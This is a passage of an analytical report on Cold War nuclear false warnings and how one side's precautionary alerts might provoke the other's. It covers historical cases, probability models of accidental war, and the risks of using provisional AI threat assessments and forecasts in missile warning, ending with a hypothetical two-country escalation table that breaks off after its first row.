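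Brown seems to have feared that the Soviets would think less of American command and control, and so be less deterred. He did not discuss the possibility that American precautions might frighten them. The two concerns can require different policies, because keeping quiet about a faulty computer protects the reputation of American command and control, but if the Soviets detect bombers starting their engines, silence leaves them without an innocent explanation.

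The Washington Post reported the false warning on 6 June, and within days NZPA-Reuter was reporting the engine starts and the take-off from Hawaii. TASS responded that the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes, and that the United States might have launched missiles at the Soviet Union a few minutes later if nobody had caught the mistake. This was wrong, since nobody had even brought the president into the call.

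Reginald Bartholomew (1980), who ran the State Department's politico-military bureau, warned the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* to expect a Soviet complaint. Because of Afghanistan, he thought a protest might come from a lower level than Brezhnev's but in a much sharper tone. He compared the computer to a burglar alarm and saw no serious risk that it would cause an American attack, but he expected the incidents to raise fears of accidental war. The Pentagon had apparently not been informing the department directly of such incidents, even though its diplomats had to answer foreign governments, and Bartholomew said the department was asking it to do so in future.

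The approach from Moscow was milder than Bartholomew expected. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, raised the alerts with the American ambassador, Thomas Watson. On 16 June, Dobrynin asked Muskie whether he had anything to say about them. According to *US-Soviet Relations* (Shulman, 1980), Muskie replied that a computer had produced erroneous signals, that these could not create a danger of war "without the interposition of human judgement", and that people had quickly caught the mistake both times. They then discussed ratification of the SALT II arms control treaty. Shulman, who wrote the official note of the meeting, had wanted a plain answer like this seven months earlier.

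Muskie's answer dealt only with the risk of mistaken American retaliation, not with how Soviet officers might interpret the precautions. Brezhnev had not explicitly raised the danger of misinterpretation either, but journalists did when they asked the Pentagon about a "chain reaction".

### What could Moscow see at the time?

Brezhnev could have learned everything in his message from newspapers. He attributed his information to "reports" throughout. The detail that Carter had not been informed could have come from a journalist, but not from a satellite or listening post. Dobrynin delivered the message two days after the first American press reports, rather than in the hours after the alarm.

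The Soviet questions of June 1980 follow the same pattern. Gromyko and Dobrynin asked about two alerts, both of which had been in the news. When Bartholomew reviewed the earlier Soviet complaints for Muskie, he mentioned none about the American reaction to the training launch of 14 March. But the Soviets had fired those missiles, so they may have preferred not to discuss the launch even if they had noticed the American response.

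Soviet intelligence may still have detected the alerts. A government that had intercepted American radio traffic would probably have cited the press anyway, to avoid revealing how much it could intercept, so the wording of the message is almost no evidence either way. The delay is slightly more informative, because Brezhnev would have had reason to contact Carter on 9 November if Soviet commanders had been badly frightened that day.

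Soviet missile-warning systems would not have shown American fighters over Oregon or bombers running their engines in Nebraska. The journalists who asked about a chain reaction imagined Soviet duty officers seeing an American alert in the data from these systems, but the systems were built to detect missiles, and none had been launched. The Soviet Union did not formally accept its early-warning satellites for service until December 1982, according to Podvig, and it had no radars close to the United States.

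Soviet intelligence could still have learned of the movements by intercepting radio messages, as it may have done when SAC dispersed its bombers in April 1978. Its best opportunity in June 1980 was probably Blue Eagle, which stayed airborne over the Pacific for several hours. Information from an intercept would have arrived more slowly than a missile warning, because someone would first have had to recognize that the traffic was unusual.

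### Why is there no sign of a Soviet military response?

Soviet forces had less reason than SAC to react within minutes. Podvig writes that they did not keep bombers on ground alert, and stored their nuclear weapons separately. Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which would give them time to prepare. Around 1970 they had considered launching missiles on warning but chose to retaliate after an attack instead, partly because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles.

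The Soviet procedure for responding to an alarm was slow. If the General Staff received a credible alarm, it would set up a call with the political and military leadership. The leaders could then send a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. They would normally decide whether to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig's account conflicts with Bruce Blair's view that both sides had come to depend on launching after an uncertain warning, but it is the more convincing one for 1979 and 1980. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, but it still planned to wait for the first explosions.

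The procedure made a mistaken Soviet launch less likely, but it did not rule out Soviet precautions. The General Staff could probably raise the readiness of its forces before any preliminary command, and Podvig thinks the threshold for that command was "not prohibitively high". Frightened Soviet leaders could have set off alerts on both sides without coming close to a launch.

If that had happened on a large scale, some trace should have survived. Podvig found almost no Soviet documents on nuclear incidents and had to rely mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but he is still fairly confident that the most serious cases are known. Even some small incidents are documented. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognized it as an error, and a single division obeyed.

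The American officials who argued over Brezhnev's message, Odom and Shulman, did not mention any Soviet alert, though both had good reason to if US intelligence had seen one. Odom could not easily have dismissed the message as propaganda if Soviet forces had reacted to the alarm, and Shulman would have had a much stronger argument than his hypothetical one about a Soviet scramble. Brown did not mention a Soviet reaction in his reports to Carter either, although censors removed parts of some of them before release.

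Both checks could have missed a small Soviet response. A regional commander might have called in extra staff for an hour, or a missile unit might have tested its communications. Because Soviet bombers were not waiting with their crews nearby, Soviet precautions would mostly have taken place in silos and underground command posts, where American intelligence could see little. Podvig was also collecting accidents and false alarms, so he might not have come across a routine increase in readiness that ended without incident.

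It is also unclear why the Soviets stayed calm. If they detected the alerts and judged them harmless, their calm is evidence that precautions of this size were safe, at least outside a crisis. If they learned of the alerts only from newspapers, nobody found out how Soviet commanders would have interpreted a hundred bombers starting their engines at night.

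## Have one side's alerts set off the other's?

Military activity on one side has sometimes led the other to raise its readiness, but in no known case did the two sides keep raising their alert levels in response to each other. The closest cases were the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet offensive forces stopped short of their highest readiness, and NATO's exercise Able Archer in 1983, when an American general advised against responding to a Soviet alert.

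Governments ordered some alerts deliberately, usually to send a message, and the other side could connect these with a dispute that both knew about. It had no such clue when the cause was a false warning. Leitenberg (1995) made a similar distinction in a draft survey of nuclear dangers, listing failures of warning systems as "self-initiated" events and crisis alerts as interactions between the superpowers. However, a sensor failure also concerns the other side once bombers start to move in response.

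### November 1961: SAC loses contact with its radars

SAC's bombers went further in November 1961 than in June 1980. *4-Minute Nightmare* (1962), Fryklund's article for the Washington Star, reported that at about five in the morning a signal board in Omaha indicated trouble at the early-warning radars that watched the Arctic. Officers tried to check with Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too. They knew that a Soviet attack might well begin by destroying the radars.

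General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway and prepare to take off. They already had hydrogen bombs aboard. Communications returned after just over four minutes, but SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Within 12½ minutes of Power's order, half of SAC's bombers were waiting to take off. Power then sent them back to routine alert.

There were reasons to doubt the warning, even at the height of the Berlin crisis. Intelligence agencies had reported no Soviet preparations for a strike and thought the Soviets had too few weapons to do more than wound the United States. But SAC had several backup circuits, so losing all of them at once seemed almost impossible without an attack. In fact, the circuits all ran together at one point, and a single fault there had produced what looked like two separate signs of war.

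Soviet observers had a better chance of noticing this alert than the 1980 alerts, because the bombers taxied and Power's order went to SAC bases worldwide. But Fryklund mentioned no Soviet reaction. He wrote about four months after the alert, when SAC and the Pentagon had just released the story and SAC was proud of how fast its crews had moved. Without evidence from the Soviet side, the case is very weak evidence on whether the two sides' alerts set each other off.

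### The Cuban missile crisis

The alerts of 1962 are the best documented, because each side was intercepting the other's communications. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, and US forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. Strategic Air Command soon went to DEFCON 2, one step short of war. It kept 66 B-52s with hydrogen bombs in the air constantly, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. American officials made sure the Soviets would overhear the alert orders.

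The Soviets did overhear, but the news was slow to reach Moscow. The National Security Agency's *A Reconsideration of the Role of SIGINT during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by its historian Robert Hanyok, draws on the archives of Soviet military intelligence. Soviet officers had noticed more SAC aircraft on alert even before Kennedy's speech. On 24 October their post in Washington apparently intercepted enough radio and telephone traffic to work out that some forces, probably SAC, had gone to DEFCON 2. Their report probably did not reach Moscow until 26 October. With the same delay, a report of SAC's alerts in June 1980 would have arrived long after they ended.

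Soviet forces went on alert three times that autumn, but the first two alerts began before the American one. History News Network's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008) summarizes what American eavesdroppers detected. On 11 September, Soviet strategic forces went to their highest readiness since the start of the Cold War and stayed there for ten days. Kennedy's call for reserves may have prompted this, or Soviet leaders may have worried that he had discovered their plan to put missiles in Cuba. They ordered a second, "precautionary, preliminary" alert on 15 October, the day after an American plane photographed the missile sites. The third alert, after Kennedy's speech, was "extraordinarily high", especially for air defence.

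Only the third alert could have been a response to the American one, and the speech alone would have been enough reason for it. Soviet offensive forces stayed below their highest readiness, perhaps to assure Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not launch first. Neither account suggests that they matched SAC's move to DEFCON 2. Even so, both sides stayed on alert for about 30 days, as Barrett, Baum and Hostetler note in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013).

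American preparations had a more dangerous effect in Cuba. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received reports that the United States was about to attack the island and that American military hospitals had been told to expect casualties. Moscow gave its commander in Cuba, General Pliyev, permission to fire on American aircraft if he believed an attack was under way. Hanyok thinks the expectation of an attack was a major reason the Soviets shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane. Schelling had described the danger that a frightened side will shoot on weaker evidence. But American forces really were preparing to strike Cuba, so the Soviets had not mistaken a precaution for preparations to attack.

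### The deliberate alerts of 1969 and 1973

President Nixon ordered a much quieter alert in October 1969. For nearly three weeks, SAC kept its bombers at higher readiness, other commands observed radio silence, and warships manoeuvred from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan (Burr and Kimball, *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, 2002). In the last few days, nuclear-armed bombers flew circuits over eastern Alaska. The White House wanted the Soviets to notice the alert without being alarmed, and kept its purpose secret even from the commanders who carried it out.

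Burr and Kimball think Nixon wanted the alert to frighten the Soviets into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the secret record found no definitive explanation for it. Nixon may instead have been trying to deter a Soviet strike on China. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained afterwards that he could not judge the alert's success because he did not know its objectives, and Soviet analysts were probably no better able to identify them.

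American intelligence looked hard for a Soviet reaction and found little. The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), written two weeks into the alert, identified only one activity that seemed clearly related to it, and censors have removed the description of that activity. There was no general Soviet alert. China did go on alert, but the CIA could not tell whether it was reacting to the United States, the Soviet Union or something else. Two Soviet ships turned back in the Red Sea, partly because American ships had arrived nearby, though a coup in Somalia also helped explain their movements.

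The next day, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Summary of Soviet Reactions to US Operations* (1969) listed "normal activity" for Soviet missile forces, air defences and ground forces. The agency also noted that a Soviet reconnaissance satellite had returned its film to earth on 25 October, and assumed that analysts would have had a first look at it by 27 October, which was apparently no faster than the radio intercepts of 1962.

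The Soviets therefore noticed some of the ships, but there is no sign that their leaders recognized a worldwide alert. Burr and Kimball (2015) found no awareness of it in Soviet memoirs. This is fairly reassuring about the smaller and shorter precautions of 1979 and 1980, at least when tensions are low.

The Pentagon was more worried about the risk in 1969. A worldwide exercise called High Heels, in which officials practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons, was due to overlap with the alert. An intelligence official warned that it "could cause a hazardous situation" if the Soviets intercepted a threatening practice message while they were watching real movements and radio silence. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

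The message of the October 1973 alert was easier to understand. Early on 25 October, during the Arab–Israeli war, Henry Kissinger and the defense secretary James Schlesinger put US forces on DEFCON 3 to deter the Soviet Union from intervening, according to the National Security Archive. The news soon leaked. CIA briefings described by JTA, a news agency, suggest that the alert was also a response to intelligence that the Soviets were shipping nuclear weapons to Egypt.

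Moscow did not respond with an alert of its own. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Politburo meetings during the war, later recalled that some members wanted to mobilize troops, but Brezhnev suggested not responding and the others agreed. The leaders knew what the dispute was about and could choose to end it. Israelyan's account is one man's memory, but it is rare direct evidence of Soviet leaders discussing whether to match an American alert.

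An alert can also grow beyond what a leader intended, a problem Sagan examined in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985). In May 1960, during a failing summit in Paris, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates asked for a discreet test of military readiness. His request was vague, and officers in Washington had to translate it into specific orders. The Joint Chiefs turned the test into a worldwide alert that the public quickly noticed.

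*The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) reports that in 1969 commanders resisted or ignored some of Nixon's orders and carried out others more vigorously than he required, depending on what suited their organizations. A Soviet analyst looking for Nixon's intentions in the military movements would partly have been seeing his commanders' preferences. The article concludes that the operation was both ineffective and dangerous. Blue Eagle's take-off in June 1980 also went beyond what the officer who triggered it had intended.

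### Able Archer and a Soviet alert that went unanswered

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters practised switching from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer. No troops took part, but it followed manoeuvres for which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) contains the most complete published collection of documents on what followed.

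Some of the exercise might have looked like preparation for a real war. Commanders used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and moved to alternate headquarters. Jones cites an Air Force report that participants repeatedly called B-52 flights "strikes" by mistake. The exercise also included a precautionary action, in which eight tankers in Britain "launched for survival". Only headquarters took part, so the tankers presumably took off just on paper, but an eavesdropper might not have known that.

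According to an American intelligence estimate of May 1984, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their readiness in response, and the Soviets flew more intelligence missions. Other reports say they also readied nuclear strike forces. The evidence for a military reaction is better than in any other case except Cuba, although much of it is still secret.

American officials disagreed about whether the Soviets were really afraid. The same estimate said that Soviet leaders did not believe a war was imminent. In December 1983 the CIA argued that Moscow was exaggerating the danger of war, partly to stop NATO from deploying new missiles. But in June 1984 the agency's director, William Casey, told Reagan that the Soviet military measures had been expensive, which made the fear look more genuine. The next day, the two officials who had led the estimate advised Casey to play this down.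 A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the fear was real, according to a summary by someone who helped write its report.

Senior NATO participants told the alliance's historian that they remembered no war scare. This is weak evidence, because the United States had removed every mention of the Soviet reaction from the version of the estimate it gave its allies. The account of Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, later chief of the Soviet General Staff, is harder to discount. He could not remember Able Archer, though he considered the larger autumn manoeuvres NATO's most dangerous exercises. Some Soviet air units probably did go on alert without the country's top leaders expecting an attack that week.

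Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the unusual Soviet activity during the exercise. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether they should raise the readiness of their own forces in response. Perroots advised him to keep watching, because there was too little evidence to justify an increase, and Minter did not order one.

If Perroots had advised the opposite, Soviet officers who suspected that the exercise was a cover for an attack would have seen real American forces getting ready during it. His restraint may have stopped the cycle of alerts after one step. But it depended partly on his not knowing what he later learned about the Soviet preparations. In 1989 he wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known.

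### A research rocket in 1995 and a flight ban in 2022

A research rocket launched from Norway caused the Russian alarm of January 1995. Russian radar operators thought it might be a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach them. Barrett and his co-authors describe this as the only case they know of in which early-warning data led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response.

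Forden wrote that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least," to launch a full-scale attack. This probably overstates how close Russia came, because considering a launch is several steps from ordering one. The case adds little evidence about mutual alerting, because there is no known American military response and the alarm lasted only minutes.

On 10 January 2022, American time, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures from some West Coast airports for less than 15 minutes after North Korea launched a missile. Early data reportedly suggested that the missile might reach the Aleutian Islands or California, but it fell into the sea near the Korean peninsula. North Korea is not known to have responded militarily to the halt in departures.

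The order to stop flights was based on a provisional reading, and anyone listening to air traffic control could have heard it. But North Korea knew it had just launched a missile and could easily guess why American controllers were nervous. The Soviet Union had been in the same position in March 1980, when its training launch set off American precautions.

### Can the record be trusted?

| Case | Cause | Did the other side notice? | Its military response | Evidence |
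|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, 1961 | Lost communications | Unknown | None known | One press report from American sources |
| United States, 1962 | Cuban crisis | Yes | High alert, with offensive forces held back | Good: intercepts and some Soviet archives |
| United States, 1969 | Secret presidential order | Some of the ships | Naval activity, no general alert | Censored American intelligence |
| United States, 1973 | Fear of Soviet intervention | Yes | None | A Soviet participant's memory |
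| Soviet air units, 1983 | NATO exercise | Yes | None | American intelligence and Perroots's account |
| Russia, 1995 | Research rocket | Unknown | None known | Good on the cause, thin on the American side |
| US flights, 2022 | Real North Korean launch | Unknown, but public | None known | Official statement and press reports |

None of these alerts led to war, but anyone able to study the record lives in a world where no alert led to a large nuclear war, whether the risk was tiny or substantial. Even without this bias, the sample is too small to show that the risk was low. If each of the seven cases had the same chance of leading to war, seven peaceful outcomes would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a chance above about 35 percent. Adding the four American precautionary responses of 1979 and 1980 lowers that limit to about 24 percent.

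The bias is weaker for the earlier steps, because if an alert had provoked a counter-alert that then died down, many people would have survived to record it. The scarcity of such exchanges is therefore better evidence than the absence of war, and it suggests that governments usually hesitate before matching an alert or don't notice it in time.

Secrecy distorts the record too. The 1969 alert stayed out of the news until the early 1980s. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suspects that many false alarms and accidents remain unknown because the people involved wanted to avoid blame. But historians may also miss alerts that nobody noticed and caused no trouble, which would make alerts seem more dangerous than they usually are.

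The historical record contains almost no false warnings in the middle of a serious crisis, the combination that worries most writers. November 1961 comes closest. Because there are so few cases to count, several researchers have tried to calculate how often to expect one.

### A false warning in a crisis: the first estimate

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the steps between a warning and a launch. They concluded that missiles with short flight times would leave leaders almost no time to tell a false warning from a real one, unless they were prepared to launch on warning. They thought both superpowers would feel forced to adopt that policy in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's records, they estimated that a false warning severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

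The result depends on a race between two clocks. One measures how long officers need to show that a warning is false, and the other how long they have before leaders must decide. Barrett and his co-authors later built a version of this into their own model. If the average time to resolve a warning is *y* minutes and leaders have *w* minutes, the chance that it is still unresolved when time runs out is

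*e*<sup>−*w*/*y*</sup>.

The *Appendix and Supplement* to their paper gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of *y*. For American leaders prepared to launch on warning, the most likely value of *w* is about 20 minutes against land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes against submarine-launched missiles. With these values, about 3 in 1,000 warnings of land-based missiles would still be unresolved at the deadline, compared with about 40 percent of warnings of submarine-launched missiles.

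Wallace and colleagues' figure of 50 percent is the chance that a crisis would produce a false warning serious enough to cause nuclear war if leaders followed a launch-on-warning policy. It is not the chance of war itself, since leaders might refuse to launch. The assumption that the Soviet side would launch on warning is also doubtful for that period if Podvig is right that Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

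### From a false warning to an annual risk of war

Barrett and colleagues added the chance of a crisis and the chance that leaders would launch, both of which the earlier study had left out. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that can lead to a disaster. In the main path, a false warning reaches a Threat Assessment Conference, officers promote it to a Missile Attack Conference, and a leader decides to fire. In a crisis, a lower-level warning that officers cannot resolve in time may be enough for a leader to fire. They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

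Their data on false warnings came from NORAD for 1977 to 1983. In each of those years, NORAD held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences, not counting routine ones, and either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences. They assumed that Russia had false warnings at the same rates and that the rates had not changed much since. They put the chance of a new crisis at 0 to 6 percent a year, most likely 2 percent, and its length at 13 to 30 days.

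| Assumption | Average annual chance of a mistaken launch | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. In the crisis-only version, the top of the range is 5,000 times the bottom. In the model, false warnings in quiet periods could also account for about half the total risk, but only if leaders would seriously consider launching then.

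The least certain input is whether a leader would launch. No one has ever launched on a false warning, and the researchers knew of only one case in which a leader considered it, the Norwegian rocket incident. From that case, they estimated an average launch probability of one in three for calm periods. They found no suitable case in a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. These figures mostly reflect a lack of data. If there had been 20 such cases without a launch, the formula used for calm periods would give an average of about 5 percent.

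Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that their treatment of this decision was one of the model's clearest weaknesses. They trusted its comparisons between policies more. In the model, the median annual risk fell from 0.9 percent to 0.3 percent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have more time to identify a false warning.

Other estimates are similar. Hellman put the chance of full-scale nuclear war from all causes at around 1 percent a year, with a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 percent. Lundgren, in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated that the chance of nuclear war over 66 years had been more than 50 percent, which at a constant rate means at least 1 percent a year. But this agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the researchers all had to work from the same few Cold War crises. Barrett and colleagues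 also took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman.

Later work has been more cautious about putting numbers on the risk. RAND used fault trees to describe three ways misinterpretation could lead to a nuclear strike, and noted that the United States did not seem to use any method consistently to assess this risk. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios and collects 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. It presents this as a first step towards an overall probability, which it does not calculate.

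### The missing response

Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Barrett and colleagues modelled how an adversary would respond to precautionary actions. Both studies followed a false warning through one side's command system to a decision on whether to launch missiles. Barrett and colleagues said they left out decisions to escalate or calm a crisis. They treated crises and false warnings as independent, so in their model the two coincide only by chance.

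Mutual alerting would violate that assumption, because a false warning could help cause the crisis. The averages in Barrett and colleagues' model imply about 1.7 Threat Assessment Conferences a year in the two countries combined, and about 2.7 crises a century. If 1 in 100 of those conferences led to precautions that frightened the other side into a crisis, there would be about 4.4 crises a century, and the crisis-only estimate of the risk of war would rise by nearly two-thirds. If 1 in 1,000 did, the estimate would rise by only about 6 percent.

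These percentages are illustrative, and the historical cases cannot show which is closer to the truth. Even the higher one may understate the added danger, because a crisis that began this way would start while officers were still trying to resolve the false warning that caused it.

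## What changes when the warning is a provisional AI assessment?

In 1979 and 1980, officers could test a warning by checking whether other sensors had detected missiles. A provisional AI assessment is an AI system's estimate of what an adversary is doing or will do that people have not yet checked against independent evidence. Officers will not always be able to test these assessments with other sensors, because some concern attacks that have not begun and radar has nothing to detect. Commanders may then take precautions earlier and keep them up for longer, which gives the adversary more time to notice them.

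### Where militaries use AI for warning

AI's role in nuclear command so far is probably limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring, according to The News (2026), which summarizes the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Governments are adopting AI faster in the sensors and intelligence that inform nuclear decisions. China, for example, has built AI into radars and early-warning platforms to help with decisions and situational awareness, according to SIPRI (2026).

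The most detailed public description of what the United States wants is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. The call, which closed on 24 September 2026, asks for software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the aim as cutting through the confusion of missile defence. The software should attribute events to particular adversaries and find "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts would miss. It should display new data within five seconds, and preferably within two.

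The call also requires a confidence score, an explanation of the reasoning and a record of where the data came from. Alerts may go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated process, or straight to other machines. These requirements show what the Pentagon wants rather than what any system can do.

Such software will have far more data than NORAD had in 1980, when there were three warning satellites. The Pentagon is developing a constellation of at least 300 to 500 in low orbit and has committed nearly 11 billion dollars to it, according to GAO (2026), the auditing office that criticized NORAD's computers in 1981. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, says new tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see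 a key role for AI in commanding Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system.

AI that advises commanders is already in use in conventional war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). Another tool goes further and proposes what to do (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

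### Scores, summaries and forecasts

SIPRI (2025) divides military decision aids into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen and those that recommend an action. A description can be a bare detection score or a written summary, which cause different problems. The examples in this table are invented.

| Output | Example | Matching precaution | How people could check it |
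|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score | 93 percent confidence that an object is a missile | Starting engines, launching a command aircraft | A second sensor, within minutes |
| Summary | Several reports suggest that missile units are leaving their bases | Recalling crews, raising alert levels | Tracing each report to its origin, over hours |
| Forecast | 4 percent chance of an attack in the next two weeks | Dispersing bombers, sending ships to sea | No direct check on intentions; the forecast expires after two weeks |

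A detection score is closest to the warnings of 1980, and the easiest to misread. If software is 93 percent confident that it has detected a missile, the chance of an attack may still be tiny, because nearly all missile launches are tests. Agahi (2026) similarly argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether one is a threat. The radar whose warning woke Odom in October 1979 had also reported "high confidence" in an object that turned out to be a falling rocket body. In its call, the Defense Innovation Unit asks for "high-confidence notifications" even when the data are degraded, which is when a careful analyst would usually be less confident.

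A well-written summary can also conceal a lack of evidence. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, and three reports arrive, each ten times as likely if an attack is coming than if one is not. If the reports are independent, the chance rises to about 9 percent, but if all three repeat a single intercepted message, it rises to only about 0.1 percent. The phrase "three reports indicate" could describe either case. A record of where the data came from helps only if it goes back to the original intercept, since three agencies can issue separately numbered reports about one message.

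Summaries could also remove clues that the data are wrong. In June 1980, Air Force personnel disbelieved the false warning partly because the numbers differed between command posts. Software that combined conflicting data into one coherent picture might have hidden that discrepancy. Software could equally have been designed to flag it, which would have been more useful than any estimate of the number of missiles.

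Forecasts change precautions the most. SAC's longest alert in June 1980 lasted 33 minutes. A two-week dispersal of bombers would last about 600 times as long and would involve unfamiliar airfields and heavy radio traffic. The adversary might still miss it, as the Soviets seem to have missed most of Nixon's three-week alert in 1969. But a satellite that could miss an engine start would have many chances to see bombers parked in new places.

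Deciding when to end the alert is also hard. A missile warning proves false when nothing lands, but a forecast of attack within two weeks cannot be proved wrong until the two weeks are over. Even then, if nothing has happened, the commanders who dispersed the bombers can say that the precaution deterred the attack. The system may then issue a new forecast for the next two weeks.

SIPRI doubts that AI will be good at predicting a nuclear attack. Software can calculate where a missile will land because the missile follows physical laws, but it may fail when it has to infer intentions from behaviour. No nuclear-armed country has ever launched a nuclear attack on another, so a system must be trained or adjusted on something else, such as conventional wars, exercises or simulations, and nobody can measure how often its forecasts would be right.

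More frequent assessments mean more opportunities for error. If a system reassesses 50 military sites every hour, it makes 438,000 assessments a year. If 1 in 100,000 were a false alarm, the system would produce more than four a year, compared with the four Threat Assessment Conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted over 18 months. The number of separate scares would be lower, because one misleading exercise might set off the alarm for several hours in a row. Frequent updates also help when an estimate rises gradually over several days, because commanders can begin with inconspicuous steps, such as checking communications, before they move any aircraft.

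If an alert goes directly to another machine, people lose a chance to stop the response. An automated link between a forecast and a precaution could cause another needless take-off like Blue Eagle's, without a conference call to trigger it.

### VRYAN, the KGB's computer model

In 1979, the Soviet KGB started using a computer model it had developed to try to predict an American attack. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that drew on intelligence sources.

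VRYAN compared the total military, economic and political power of the Soviet Union and the United States, rather than calculating the probability of an attack. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* reports that the comparison used more than 40,000 weighted elements. American power was fixed at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 but wanted a margin of safety at 70. At 40, the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and military leaders would tell the Politburo that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Soviet score had fallen to 45 by 1984. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo received a report every month.

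KGB analysts linked this number to an American attack by assuming that the United States might strike if it became decisively superior, so they treated any sign of Soviet weakness as a warning. The index would have fallen from 45 to 40 if American power had grown by 12.5 percent while Soviet power stayed the same. An economic boom could have contributed to that growth even if no American general was planning an attack. The KGB had also chosen factors that it thought had decided the Second World War, and these were a poor guide to whether a president would start a nuclear war.

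Soviet leaders may have trusted the model anyway. The board noted that almost all of them had trained as engineers, and thought a seemingly scientific method would have appealed to them. One source claimed that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if the figure fell below 40. That claim deserves little weight, because the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on VRYAN and said VRYAN's influence on Soviet leaders was unclear.

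The KGB also sent people to look for signs of an attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a warning system called Project RYaN, on which the KGB worked with East German intelligence from 1981 to 1989. Agents were told to make Western plans for a first strike the "main objective" of their reporting, according to the National Security Archive (2018). Such instructions give agents a strong reason to report anything suspicious and little reason to report that nothing is happening. An AI system that learned from those reports would acquire the same bias, however good its calculations were.

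Soviet precautions in those years resembled the ones a long-range forecast would call for. The Warsaw Pact recalled reservists, soldiers stopped helping with the harvest, and missile submarines went to higher readiness. The board does not say that VRYAN caused these measures, but they show how far precautions can spread into ordinary life when leaders fear an attack at some unknown time. American intelligence mostly dismissed these signs as propaganda, which the board thought gave the president an understated view of the danger.

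The board blamed the estimates, in which analysts had defended one firm conclusion instead of setting out several possible explanations, with the probability of each and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. An AI summary that gives a commander a single interpretation would repeat that mistake.

### When each system watches the other

If two countries both use AI to forecast attacks, each system could treat the other country's precautions as new evidence of an attack, leading both countries to raise their alert levels in turn.

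China may have particular reason to react early. A New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers feared American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). A commander with that fear might move mobile missiles out of their bases at the first sign of trouble. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure for now, but thinks smaller ones may become more vulnerable.

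This scenario and its numbers are hypothetical. Countries A and B have nuclear weapons and are in a tense dispute, but neither intends to attack. Each has an AI system that estimates the chance that the other will attack within two weeks. Both estimates start at 0.1 percent, and each country has decided to disperse its forces if its estimate passes 1 percent.

| Day | What happens | A's estimate | B's estimate |
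|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B delivers fuel to a missile base for an exercise. A intercepts one message about it, which appears in three reports | 2.9% | 0.1% |
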